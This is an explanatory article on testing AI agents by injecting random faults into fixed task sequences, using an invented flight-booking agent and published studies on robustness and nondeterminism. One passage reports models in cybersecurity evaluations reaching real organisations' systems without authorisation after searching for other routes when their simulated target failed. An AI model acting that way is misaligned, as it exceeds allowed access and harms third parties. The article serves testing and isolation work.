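# Testing AI agents with random perturbations in fixed task sequences

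## What random perturbation testing is and why ordinary use misses failures

Random perturbation testing shows how an AI agent behaves when something goes wrong, or is just different from usual, in the middle of a task. The tester keeps the task, tools and surrounding software fixed, and disturbs individual runs in randomly chosen ways. Software engineers have tested ordinary programs in similar ways for decades. The method also suits agents because they work through many steps, and a disturbance at one step can change everything that follows.

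An agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools and reading the results. Suppose an airline uses one to change flight bookings, and a customer asks to fly on Friday instead of Thursday. The agent looks up her customer record, fetches the booking, reads the fare rules, searches for Friday flights, requests a price for the change, holds a seat, reissues the ticket against payment and sends a confirmation. Each of these eight steps is a tool call: the model writes the name of a tool and its arguments, a program executes the call, and the result is added to the text that the model reads next. That program, called the scaffold, also contains the prompts, the tool definitions, the memory and the rules for retrying and stopping. The trajectory is the record of one run, with its messages, calls and results in order. Suppose also that the agent gets the change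 right in 90% of undisturbed runs.

A perturbation is a change the tester deliberately makes to what the agent reads or how its environment responds. For example, the seat-hold tool might time out, the price might be yesterday's, or the customer might interrupt with a question about luggage. The word comes from work on conventional software, where *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (Zhang, Morin and colleagues, 2018) defines it as a controlled change to a program's execution flow, state or environment. A family of perturbations is a rule that covers many cases, such as "one of the eight calls times out". The random generator might draw a single instance from that family, such as "the sixth call times out".

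The task sequence stays fixed. It consists of the starting state, the user's messages and the stages the tester expects the run to go through. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), whose test domains include travel booking, formally defines a task as a description $d$, a starting state $S_0$, a set of tools $T$ and a check $v$. A run is a chain of tool calls that leads from $S_0$ to some final state $S_f$, and it succeeds if $v(S_f, S_0) = 1$. A perturbation usually changes the wording of $d$ or what a tool in $T$ returns, and leaves $S_0$ and $v$ unchanged. Tool faults come from a small piece of code that sits between the agent and the tools. At every call it draws a number between 0 and 1 and, depending on the draw, lets the call through, returns an error, or returns an altered result.

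### The arithmetic of rare conditions

Why go to this trouble, when the tester could run the agent a few hundred times and see what breaks? Suppose that one tool response in 2,000 arrives cut off halfway, and that the agent mishandles this half the time, for instance by reading a truncated list of flights as the complete list. (These numbers are invented too.) A run with eight calls meets the condition with probability

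$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{2000}\right)^8 \approx 0.4\%.$$

Half of those encounters go wrong, so about 0.2% of runs fail for this reason. In 100 ordinary runs, the chance of at least one such failure is $1 - 0.998^{100}$, or about 18%. A tester would need about 1,500 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A failure caused by a truncated response is also easy to overlook. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, 100 ordinary runs will include about ten failures from other causes, and a single failure from truncation would be hard to notice among them. If the tester truncates a response in every run, about 50 of 100 runs will fail because of it. It would take roughly 25,000 ordinary runs to produce the same number of these failures.

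Even a failure in 0.2% of runs can matter at scale. An airline that handles 10,000 changes a day would botch about 20 of them daily from that cause alone, and there are many other causes.

When testers force the condition, they no longer learn how common it is. The rate of failures in real use is how often runs meet the condition multiplied by how often the agent then mishandles it. Forced runs measure only the second factor, so the first has to come from another source, such as the airline's logs. Without it, testers can't work out how many customers will notice from the finding that the agent "fails half the time on truncated responses".

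The calculation also treats calls as independent, but real faults often cluster. When a service goes down for twenty minutes, many calls fail in a row, and then none fail for a week. For a given average rate, clustering makes any one run less likely to hit the fault, so 100 test runs on a quiet afternoon would probably be even less informative than the 18% suggests.

A failure rate of one half may well be too pessimistic for simple tool errors. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) injected tool and authentication faults with probability 0.2 in tests of 15 models on two sets of tasks, and most models did nearly as well as without the faults. Rewording the instructions still caused problems, though how much varied a lot between models. They used only one scaffold for each set of tasks, and a different one could have given different results.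 Suppose then that the booking agent mishandles only one truncated response in twenty. A hundred forced runs would show about five failures, while 100 ordinary runs would have a 2% chance of showing even one. Forcing the condition increases the expected number of failures by a factor of about 250 in both cases, because the increase depends only on how rarely ordinary runs meet the condition.

### Agents that know only one path

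With enough money, a tester could catch rare failures by running the agent more times. More runs help far less when a failure depends on conditions that the tests never produce. If the seat hold always succeeds in the test environment, no run reaches the state in which the customer has paid and the hold has lapsed. The tester won't learn what the agent would do in that state, however many runs they do.

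The clearest demonstration comes from the Arcade Learning Environment, which lets learning programs play games for the Atari 2600, a 1970s console. Researchers have used it for years to compare these programs. The original version was deterministic. Each game began in the same state, and the same actions always led to the same outcome. A program could therefore score well by memorising a good sequence of button presses, without reacting to anything on the screen.

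Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, examined the Brute, a program that stores the action sequences it has tried and replays the best one so far, occasionally taking a random action to look for something better. In an earlier comparison, it had beaten the best learning method of the day on 45 of 55 games. They introduced "sticky actions", which give the game a 0.25 probability at every time step of repeating the player's previous action instead of executing the new one. They tested the Brute with and without sticky actions, and did the same with DQN, a neural network that learns to choose its actions from the screen image.

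| Average score | Brute, no disturbance | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, no disturbance | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

Without the disturbance, the Brute scored about twice as high as DQN on Asterix and Space Invaders. The disturbance cut the Brute's score by about 96% on Asterix and about 90% on Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely changed.

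Both programs trained and played under sticky actions, so the collapse shows that memorising fails as a way of learning in a disturbed game, but it doesn't quite show a finished player breaking down. A 2015 experiment by Hausknecht and Stone, which Machado and colleagues reproduce, is a closer match for agent testing. A player that had memorised its way through undisturbed games did significantly worse under several mild forms of randomness. A similar player trained with some randomness scored lower in undisturbed games but held up better in disturbed ones, so a tester who looked only at undisturbed games would have chosen the player that handled randomness worse.

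It matters a lot where the randomness enters. An older remedy, the random no-op start, begins each game with a random number of do-nothing actions, so the starting position varies slightly. The rest of the game is still deterministic, and Brute-like programs still do well, presumably because they can memorise one sequence for each starting position. In Freeway the delayed start has no effect. For the booking agent, the equivalent would be varying the customer's name and travel date, then letting all eight calls succeed. That is worth doing, but it leaves most of the path unchanged.

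Sticky actions were also meant to disturb play without making the games harder for a player that reacts to what happens. Replacing the player's actions with random ones fails this requirement. In Q\*bert, where the character hops around a pyramid, one random hop can throw it off the edge however good the player is. Similarly, if a tester shuts down the whole booking system for the whole run, every agent fails to change the flight, so the test can't show which agents handle disruptions better.

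A language model's runs differ from one another even when nothing disturbs them, but the differences are limited. When Rabanser and colleagues repeated each task five times, agents tended to choose similar kinds of action each time and varied mostly in the order. People also tune prompts and retry rules by watching test runs, so a scaffold can come to fit the usual path even if the model has memorised nothing.

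### Where the method comes from

*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) traces testing with random inputs to the 1950s, the age of punch cards. Its modern form began with *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities* by Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989). One of the three researchers was working from home over a telephone line during a thunderstorm when rain put stray characters into his commands, and he noticed that the noise was crashing basic programs. People commonly assumed that such programs were sound because everybody used them all the time. The researchers wrote a generator of random characters, called fuzz, and ran it on 88 utilities across seven versions of UNIX. Between a quarter and a third of the programs crashed or hung, depending on the version. Heavy use had left many failures in place that a simple random test found.

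The approach, which became known as fuzz testing, contributed both the random draw and a way to repeat it. The generator accepts a seed, a number that fixes its output, so a tester can produce the same noise again. Miller and colleagues deliberately used a coarse criterion, under which a program failed if it crashed or hung, and did not check whether its output was correct. They also mention an existing practice in network testing that closely resembles fault injection for agents, in which a module in the data stream randomly destroys or modifies packets. Fuzz testing is still in everyday use. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (Shafique, Miller and Heymann, 2026) applied the original fuzz tools and newer ones to ten Linux utilities written by a coding agent, and found them typically as reliable as the human-written versions, though more prone to hang. The study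 tested the programs the agent had written and did not perturb the agent itself.

Most wrong results are not crashes, so a test needs another way to detect them. With *QuickCheck* (Claessen and Hughes, 2000), the programmer writes a property that should always hold, such as that reversing a list twice gives back the original list, and the tool checks it on 100 random inputs. Claessen and Hughes also insisted that the tester consider which inputs the generator is likely to produce. In one of their examples, a function for inserting an item into a sorted list passed all 100 tests, but a count showed that only 19 of them had involved a list with more than one element. A booking test could go wrong in the same way if most of the faults in 100 perturbed runs happened to affect the confirmation message.

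A fault injection is a perturbation that makes a tool, message or service fail or return something wrong. The technique developed separately, among engineers who study how computer systems survive failing parts. Hsueh, Tsai and Iyer explain in *Fault Injection Techniques and Tools* that it is particularly hard to recreate a failure scenario in a large, complex system. This is the same problem as in the arithmetic above, and the engineers dealt with it by causing failures themselves.

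Netflix applied this to its live service. Its tool Chaos Monkey shuts down randomly chosen servers during business hours, while engineers stand by. Netflix (2011) compared this to puncturing your own tyre every Sunday to practise changing it. According to ACM Queue, the tool makes its random selection once an hour, and the team behind each service can change the probability of a shutdown or opt out. *Chaos Engineering* (2017), an account of the practice at Netflix, adds a way to judge the outcome. Engineers choose a measure of normal operation that is visible from outside the system and predict how the disturbance will affect it, rather than looking for a particular error inside.

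Zhang and colleagues distinguish chaos engineering from traditional fault injection by where the test runs. Chaos engineering disturbs the production system, while traditional fault injection usually happens offline. By that standard, most agent testing is fault injection, because testing in production could harm real customers, for example if an airline's agent charged them twice after a timeout. Gupta calls his faults chaos engineering even though they occur in simulated domains.

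### Attacks and repetition

An adversarial attack also disturbs an agent, but an opponent chooses the most damaging disturbance available. Suppose one wording in a million, placed in the remarks field of a booking, would get the agent to refund a stranger. A test with 1,000 randomly chosen wordings has a 0.1% chance of including it. An attacker can keep trying, or work out the wording from what is known about the model, and needs to succeed only once. Random testing estimates an agent's average performance over the disturbances in the family. That average is the right measure for timeouts and clumsy phrasing, but it provides almost no evidence of security. Rabanser and colleagues therefore limit their measurements to natural variation and incidental faults, excluding attacks. Guided search, which uses earlier results to choose the next disturbance, falls between random testing and an attack.

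Repeating a task without perturbations shows how much an agent varies when the tester changes nothing. Rabanser and colleagues call this consistency and measure it separately from robustness to disturbances. The variation persists even at temperature zero, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from the model's choice of words, because of small numerical differences on the servers. By repeating the task, a tester would learn that the booking agent succeeds in 90% of undisturbed runs, but not what happens when a response arrives cut off, if no response in those runs ever does. Perturbed runs are still hard to interpret without this baseline, because one run in ten fails anyway, and a run that failed after a timeout might have failed without it.

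## Fixing the task sequence, the scaffold and the baseline

The booking agent's 90% success rate applies only to one combination of model, scaffold and test environment. If any of these changes between the undisturbed and the disturbed runs, the tester can't tell whether a drop in success came from the disturbance. In *Challenges in Testing Large Language Model Based Software*, Dobslaw, Feldt and colleagues (2025) define a system under test as a component (such as a prompt or an agent's role), a model and a configuration. Under their definition, even a new temperature setting creates a different system.

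The scaffold, the program around the model, can affect results as much as the model does. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) tested three models with two scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that ask an agent to fix a reported problem in real software. Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with a minimal scaffold and 34.9% with a more elaborate one. DeepSWE-preview, which had been trained with the elaborate scaffold, solved 31.4% with the minimal scaffold and 34.4% with the elaborate one. Devstral-2 therefore led by 32 points with the minimal scaffold, but the two models were about level with the elaborate one. Changing the scaffold can also change how models rank on robustness.

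### What to hold constant

The tester first fixes the exact version of the model. Providers often offer a name such as "latest", which may point to a different model next month. *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers* (2026), which called each of several hosted models 200 times, provides a useful example of what to record. It logs the model name requested, the name returned, the address of the service, the parameters sent and the time, and marks the providers' undisclosed default settings as unknown. But a request for "mistral-large-latest" returned the same name, so the record doesn't show which version answered. The study did make all its calls within three minutes, which left providers little time to swap the model.

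Setting the temperature to zero won't always make runs repeatable, because some models don't support it. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's interface rejects a temperature setting for its reasoning models, while DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts the setting and ignores it. Two identical requests to DeepSeek's R1 at temperature zero gave the same correct answer through different derivations.

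Even where setting the temperature to zero reduces variation, it can make the agent perform worse. With the minimal scaffold, DeepSWE-preview's success rate fell from 31.4% at its recommended temperature of 1.0 to 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's barely changed. An airline that runs its agent at temperature 1.0 should therefore test it at 1.0 and accept the extra variation.

The prompts, tool definitions, retry rules and limits on steps and time belong together in one saved version of the scaffold. Even then, if a task includes a ten-minute seat hold and the model's provider is slow, the hold may lapse in one run and not in the next. *ContractBench* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks include expiry times and rate limits, avoids this with a virtual clock that doesn't depend on real time. Each task also has a fixed budget of steps and virtual time, and seeds control every random element in the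 environment. Repeated runs still gave different results on some tasks. Eight of the 33 tasks accounted for most of the variation, which came from the agents' own choices when an expiry or a rate limit was close.

Each run also needs a fresh copy of the starting state. If one run moves the customer's booking to Friday and the next uses the same database, the next run begins with the task already done. Resetting the booking may not be enough, because a held seat, an open session or a note in the agent's memory can remain. Rebuilding the whole environment is safer than undoing only the changes the tester knows about.

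### How tightly to fix the sequence

In the strictest test, the tester records one run and replays it, so that every model and tool call returns what it returned in the recording. Any change in the outcome must come from the scaffold's code, and the tester can reproduce a scaffold bug at will. But the agent makes no new decisions during the replay. If the tester inserts a timeout at the seat hold, the next model message is still the one recorded after the hold succeeded, and the run goes on to payment.

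Replaying recorded tool results to a live model works only if the model makes the same calls as in the recording. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) measured how similar a model's calls are across repeated runs. Six models from 2024 and 2025 attempted each of 19 tasks ten times at temperature 1.0, using simulated tools that always returned the same result for the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between two runs averaged 0.87 for the sequence of tools and 0.69 for the arguments. The final messages were identical less than 5% of the time. If a replay returns results only for exact matches, a model that writes a date in a different format gets no result. A simulated booking system avoids this problem because it can answer any valid call.

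Most perturbation tests work best with such a simulation, scripted user messages, and an agent that is free to choose its calls. The customer's words and the booking system's rules are then the same in every run, so a difference between clean and perturbed runs points to the perturbation or to the agent's own variation.

The script is the weak point because, as Dobslaw and colleagues observe, later inputs in a conversation often depend on earlier outputs. Suppose the script contains the request for Friday and then "Yes, go ahead". After a timeout, a sensible agent may ask whether the customer would rather take a later flight or wait, and "Yes, go ahead" doesn't answer that question. The run may then fail because of the script. Such failures will be more common in perturbed runs, where the agent has more reason to ask, so they will look like an effect of the fault. Standing answers such as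 "the earliest flight, up to €80 extra" help, but the agent still gets no chance to show how it handles a customer who misunderstands it or changes her mind.

The loosest test fixes only the goal and the starting state. Another language model plays the customer, and sometimes the tools as well, and responds to what the agent does. The tester learns whether a whole conversation, including the agent's questions, reaches the goal. The UK's AI Security Institute used such a set-up in its *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). Without enough guidance, the simulating model could invent suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results or fail to act like a realistic user, so the institute gave the agent under test a predefined set of tools and a detailed system prompt. A single scenario could also branch into several conversations, which complicated the statistics. For the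 booking agent, the simulated customer's behaviour would vary between runs as well as the agent's, so the tester would need more runs to see the effect of a fault. Some runs might never reach the call the tester planned to disturb.

### Why identical runs still differ

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score $z_i$ for each candidate token $i$, and the usual rule, which *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) sets out, turns the scores into probabilities at temperature $T$:

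$$P(i,T) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If "search" scores 2, "price" scores 1 and these are the only options, the model picks "search" 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5. At temperature zero, the software picks the option with the highest score.

The scores themselves, however, differ slightly between identical requests. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions affects the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, shows that the differences between requests come mainly from server load. A server processes simultaneous requests in batches, and the software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. The booking agent's output can therefore depend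 on how many other people are using the service. A common explanation is that the many parallel processors in a graphics chip may finish in any order, but the same multiplication repeated on the same chip gives identical results.

The lab gave a large open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, they split, with 992 giving his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the lab switched to code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate trial with a smaller model, this code took 42 seconds to process 1,000 requests instead of 26. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the loss of throughput at roughly 33% and notes that hosted services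 do not currently guarantee determinism. The fix is therefore available mainly to testers who run the model on their own machines.

Hardware adds to the variation, because successive requests to a hosted model may go to different chips. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the chips also changed the answers. Reasoning models were especially affected, because a small early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), models whose token probabilities lie close to 0 or 1 are less sensitive, and short answers contain fewer tokens that could vary. The booking agent will probably fetch the customer record first in every run, but it may ask before accepting a higher fare in some runs and not in others.

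Agents produce a lot of text and then read it back, so small differences can grow. Bjarnason and colleagues ran all 500 tasks ten times for each combination of model, scaffold and temperature. The best and worst of ten rounds with the same settings differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. Runs often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. The tool-calling agents in Yagubyan's experiment also diverged early, and 60% of first differences occurred in the first two steps.

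A seed lets the tester repeat the same fault, but the model may still respond differently the second time. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) states that testers must control, replay or at least log the random elements to reproduce a failure, and that current testing frameworks give little help with this. Testers often can't control these elements in a hosted model, so a complete log of every run is even more important.

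### Testing the scaffold without the model

Much of the scaffold is ordinary code, which testers can check without this variation. They can give it a canned model reply that requests a seat hold, make the hold time out twice, and check that the scaffold follows its retry rules and doesn't send the payment early.

Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, built a test suite for the parts of a working food-ordering agent's scaffold that need no model call, such as recalculating prices and deciding when to escalate a request. The suite ran 225 cases in 2.39 seconds without calling a model, while a single live conversation took a median of 73 seconds. To see whether the suite could locate a fault, they disabled one part of the scaffold at a time. In six of seven trials the overall pass rate fell by only 1.7 to 5.9 points, which a tester could easily take for noise in live runs.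 The pass rate on cases written for the disabled part fell by 25 to 91 points. They concede that some of this drop is inevitable, because tests for a part should fail when it breaks. Most of the other cases gave the same results as before, which is more informative.

A pass in such a suite means that the code behaves as it did before, whether or not that behavior is correct. The suite also misses any failure it has no cases for. After one round of fixes, the ordering agent failed to place about half of the orders that customers had explicitly confirmed. Human reviewers caught the problem, but the suite still had no cases for the layer responsible. When Zhang, Wang and Lei recreated two other bugs from the agent's history, the suite detected neither.

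Even a perfect suite of tests with canned model replies would not test the model's decisions. *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (Red Hat, 2026) describes an update that passes every test with a canned model and then starts a web search whenever a user writes "Hello". For the booking agent, canned replies can show that the scaffold passes a timeout message on to the model, but only live runs can show whether the model then tells the customer that her seat is safe. The canned tests are still worth running first, because a bug in the retry code could otherwise spoil dozens of perturbed runs and look like a weakness of the model.

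### Clean runs and an idle injector

A clean run uses the same task, scaffold and starting state as a perturbed run, but without any perturbation. Perturbed runs also include the injector, the code that produces the faults, which can disturb a run even when it injects nothing. The injector slightly delays every call. It may also unpack each tool result and write it out again with the fields in a different order, and Rabanser and colleagues count such reordering as a perturbation. To measure these effects, the tester needs a second set of control runs with the injector installed and its fault probability set to zero.

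Zhang, Wang and Lei found a flaw in their own test setup only when they ran the baseline twice with nothing disabled and the results changed. They had been reusing one running system for successive passes through their suite. An order from one pass survived into the next and caused the cases that list a customer's orders to fail. The same false failures appeared whichever part of the scaffold they had disabled, and looked like a real dependency between the parts. Building a new system for each pass removed the failures.

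Their tests involved no model, so any change revealed a problem. With a live agent, 18 successes without the injector and 16 with an idle one would be very weak evidence of a problem. The tester can get a clearer answer by leaving the model out of this check too. This means sending the calls from a recorded run to fresh copies of the simulated booking system, with and without the idle injector, and comparing the results character by character. Live control runs are still useful for detecting effects that build up, such as small delays that eventually push a run past its time limit.

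The tester should also mix clean, idle-injector and perturbed runs in random order over the same hours. If all the clean runs happen on Monday and all the perturbed ones on Thursday, a change at the model's provider can look like an effect of the perturbation.

### Checking isolation before the first fault

Before making the payment tool time out, the tester has to make sure it isn't the real one, or a retry could charge a real customer twice.

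*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes a much more serious lapse in isolation. In tests where models had to break into simulated systems, the prompt stated that they had no internet access. They did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside partner, and neither company knew. Models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest incidents dated from April, but Anthropic did not discover them until July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to review 141,006 runs, six of which were involved.

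A booking agent has no instructions to attack anything, so the risk is smaller. But a prompt can misdescribe the network in any kind of test, and past transcripts are a poor way to find out, because a random sample of 1,000 from those 141,006 runs would have had only about a 4% chance of including at least one of the six. In two of the three incidents, the model looked elsewhere after it had trouble reaching its simulated target. Fault injection deliberately creates a similar situation, because a broken tool gives the agent a reason to look for another way.

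Anthropic concludes that carefully checking every path to the internet before the tests, and monitoring the logs live, would have helped to reveal the problem sooner. For the booking agent, the tester can block outside connections by default and issue credentials that work only in the simulation. The tester then tries to reach the live booking system, the payment service and the mail server from inside the environment, and every attempt should fail. The tester needs to repeat the check once the injector is in place, because the injector is new code and may have its own connections.

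### A baseline for the flight change

For the booking agent, the preparation might look like this (all details are invented):

- **Model:** the tester requests a dated version, uses the temperature from live service, and lists the provider's undisclosed defaults as unknown.
- **Scaffold:** one saved version contains the prompts, the eight tool definitions, the retry rules, and limits of 20 steps and 15 simulated minutes.
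- **Starting state:** each run gets a new simulated booking system in which it is Monday at 09:00, the customer has a Thursday ticket, and three Friday flights have free seats.
- **User messages:** the customer asks for Friday and later confirms, with standing answers about departure time and extra cost.
- **Isolation:** attempts to reach live services from inside the environment fail, both with and without the injector.
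- **Control runs:** 20 clean runs and 20 runs with an idle injector take place in random order among the perturbed ones.

From each run the tester saves:

- the model name returned, the settings sent, and the start and end times;
- the full trajectory, with the exact arguments and result of every tool call and the time it took;
- the number of steps, any retries, and the reason the run stopped;
- the final state of the simulated system, including the ticket, held seats, charges and messages sent;
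- the verdict and, for a failure, the first step that went wrong.

The agent succeeds in 18 of the 20 clean runs. That matches the 90% figure, though with so few runs the true rate could plausibly lie between about 70% and 97%. In one failure the agent booked the Friday of the following week, and in the other it repeated the flight search until it reached the step limit. The tester keeps both trajectories to compare with the failures in the perturbed runs.

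## Designing the families of perturbation

The rule for a family of perturbations specifies what to change, how to change it, and what to leave alone. For the booking agent, one family might cut off the end of the list that the flight search returns. It would keep at least one suitable Friday flight in the list and leave the customer's request, the other seven tools and the check at the end of the run unchanged. Each draw from the family cuts the list at a different point.

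Testers are most likely to forget the third part. Without it, the random generator would sometimes cut every Friday flight from the list. If a repeated search returned the same shortened list, no agent could make the change, but the run would still count as a failure.

A rule can also be too broad. The rule "something goes wrong with the seat hold" covers both timeouts, which the agent can retry, and false confirmations, which it may never notice. If the two are equally common in the test, a success rate of 70% could be the average of 95% on timeouts and 45% on false confirmations.

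### A grid of targets and types

A tester who lists families from memory will probably start with timeouts and may never get to an outdated procedure. Xu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *AgentPerturb*, take a more systematic approach. They cross four targets with three types of change, which gives twelve families. The targets are the user's request, the written procedure for the task, the context carried over from earlier conversations, and the tool description, which covers the tools' names and arguments as well as what they do. The change removes information the agent needs, adds irrelevant information, or replaces correct information with something wrong. For the booking agent, the grid might look like this (all the examples are invented):

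| Target | Missing | Redundant | Incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| User request | The customer asks for "a later flight" without naming the day | She adds a long story about the wedding she is flying to | She misspells her destination |
| Procedure | The step for checking the fare rules is gone | An old procedure for group bookings sits beside the current one | The ticket reissue comes before the seat hold |
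| Carried-over context | A summary of an earlier chat omits her €80 limit | The summary also covers a trip she took last year | The summary puts her on the Wednesday flight |
| Tool description | The seat-hold tool's description omits a required argument | The list includes a second flight-search tool that doesn't exist | The description gives the seat hold 24 hours, but it lasts ten minutes |

In every cell, the agent needs a way to find out the truth. It can ask the customer which day she means, and her booking record shows that she is on the Thursday flight. The false 24-hour description is fair only if the result of the hold gives the real expiry time.

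Incorrect user requests are the hardest perturbations to design. If the customer writes "Saturday" and the check still expects a Friday ticket, the perturbation has changed the task. Xu and colleagues give the example of a coding request edited to name a different target branch, which seems to break their own rule that the goal must stay the same. Their instructions to the language model that wrote the edits are stricter. They allow typos, a tool name in the wrong case, or a customer who corrects herself mid-sentence.

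An "incorrect" request is therefore much milder than an "incorrect" procedure. The redundant cells vary too, since requests and procedures get at least 300 words of padding, while the tool list gets three to six extra tools. When one cell does more damage than another, it may be partly because its edits are stronger.

### Ten models on the grid

Xu and colleagues, some of whom work at Tencent, applied the twelve families to ten recent models from seven providers, including Tencent's Hunyuan-3-High. They took 25 tasks from each of two benchmarks. APEX-Agents contains professional work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its grader gives partial credit. Toolathlon contains long jobs across ordinary software applications, and each run passes or fails. Every task had one clean version and one perturbed version per family. All the models used the same scaffold, Codex CLI.

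| Model | APEX-Agents, clean | APEX-Agents, perturbed | Relative loss | Toolathlon, clean | Toolathlon, perturbed | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 85.5 | 80.6 | 5.7% | 34.0 | 29.7 | 12.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.0 | 68.2 | 15.8% | 32.0 | 28.3 | 11.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 84.0 | 80.3 | 4.4% | 32.0 | 24.1 | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 88.0 | 47.0 | 46.6% | 28.0 | 21.4 | 23.6% |
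| Kimi-K3 | 40.0 | 39.0 | 2.5% | 32.0 | 23.0 | 28.1% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 68.0 | 58.4 | 14.1% | 24.0 | 16.4 | 31.7% |
| Hunyuan-3-High | 64.0 | 54.1 | 15.5% | 16.0 | 8.3 | 48.1% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 64.0 | 36.4 | 43.1% | 12.0 | 7.1 | 40.8% |
| GLM-5.2 | 72.0 | 52.3 | 27.4% | 16.0 | 7.1 | 55.6% |
| GLM-5.1 | 56.0 | 33.3 | 40.5% | 24.0 | 18.7 | 22.1% |
| Average score | 70.3 | 55.0 | 21.8% | 25.0 | 18.4 | 26.4% |

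The relative losses in the last row are losses in the average score. On Toolathlon, the average of the ten models' individual relative losses is higher, at about 30%, because some of the weakest models lost the largest shares of their scores. In points, the average score fell less on Toolathlon (6.6) than on APEX-Agents (15.3).

Scores on clean tasks were a poor predictor of robustness. Hunyuan-3-High and Qwen3.8-Max both scored 64.0 on clean APEX-Agents tasks, but Qwen's score fell almost three times as much under perturbation. Models that scored higher on a general capability index tended to lose less, but with only ten models the trend was not statistically significant on either benchmark.

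According to the paper's appendix, each model ran each version of each task once, so a clean score rests on 25 runs and a perturbed score on 300 runs of the same 25 tasks. With so few clean runs, the result of a single task can substantially change a model's measured loss. Kimi-K3 looks like the most robust model on APEX-Agents, with a loss of 2.5%, but if it had earned full credit on one more clean task that it failed, its clean score would have been 44 and its loss 11.4%. On Toolathlon, 25 pass-or-fail runs can only produce scores that are multiples of four, so GPT-5.6-Sol's clean score of 34.0 must come from a different number of runs.

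The general result is much firmer. All ten models lost points on both benchmarks, and one or two lucky clean runs can't explain a drop as large as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's 41 points. The Toolathlon scores are also limited to 25 of the benchmark's 79 tasks. Xu and colleagues reported only the tasks for which the clean run and all twelve perturbed runs finished within their computing budget, and these may well differ from the rest.

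### Which families did the most damage

Xu and colleagues report separate results for each family on both benchmarks for only five of the models, so each family's average comes from 125 perturbed runs per benchmark. All twelve families share the same clean runs, so a lucky clean run makes every family look worse by the same amount and doesn't affect their order.

On APEX-Agents, incorrect procedures reduced performance the most, but several other families came close. On Toolathlon, missing information in the user's request reduced performance far more than any other family did. The agents could have asked a simulated user for the missing details, and presumably much of the loss came from agents that went ahead without asking.

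A tester who can't run all twelve families might prefer to cover the four targets before the three types, because families with the same target tended to overlap slightly more in which tasks they hurt. The average correlation was 0.45 between families that shared a target and 0.37 between families that shared only a type. But it was 0.39 between families that shared neither, so the pattern is faint.

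Small edits to tool descriptions can do more harm than large ones. Xu and colleagues grouped Hunyuan-3-High's results under perturbed tool descriptions by the kind of edit. Rewriting a description lowered the success rate by 21.1 points, while removing a tool lowered it by 5.3 and adding a fake one by 4.3. One rewritten description falsely claimed that a tool could read only certain kinds of file. Xu and colleagues suggest that a missing tool is easy to notice, whereas a tool with a false description still works and produces no error. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on few runs. The 21.1-point drop is a net loss of four runs out of 19, and the other two drops are one run each.

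Success rates also don't measure how many extra tokens an agent uses to recover from a perturbation. Hunyuan-3-High used 73% more tokens in the average successful run when its input was perturbed, and achieved 44% fewer successes per million tokens. Median token use barely changed, but a few runs got into something like a loop and used far more tokens. The booking agent has a limit of 20 steps, so some runs like these would stop early and count as failures.

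Xu and colleagues also read 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a perturbed task after succeeding on the clean one. In 27 of them, the model never remarked that anything might be wrong. In two, it expressed a passing doubt. In the last, the model identified a problem and gave up without asking the user or checking the source again. It never raised the possibility that its input had contained errors from the start. The most common first mistake, in 13 runs, was to accept a wrong value and carry it through to the answer.

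For example, in one APEX-Agents run, the agent had to work out how much value an acquisition would add to the buyer, which requires a ratio called the buyer's trading multiple. The perturbation had removed that number, 17.1, from notes carried over from an earlier conversation, but the number still appeared twice in a slide deck the agent could open. The agent searched the deck only for a different figure and reported $2,097 million instead of the correct $5,871.6 million.

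The 30 runs can't show whether voicing a doubt helps, because they are all failures, and any run in which a doubt led to a recovery would have been left out. They also account for little of the model's large drop on APEX-Agents. Its score fell from 88 to 47 over 300 runs, which is equivalent to losing full credit on about 123 runs, but only ten of the 30 failures come from that benchmark. The rest of the drop was presumably lost partial credit.

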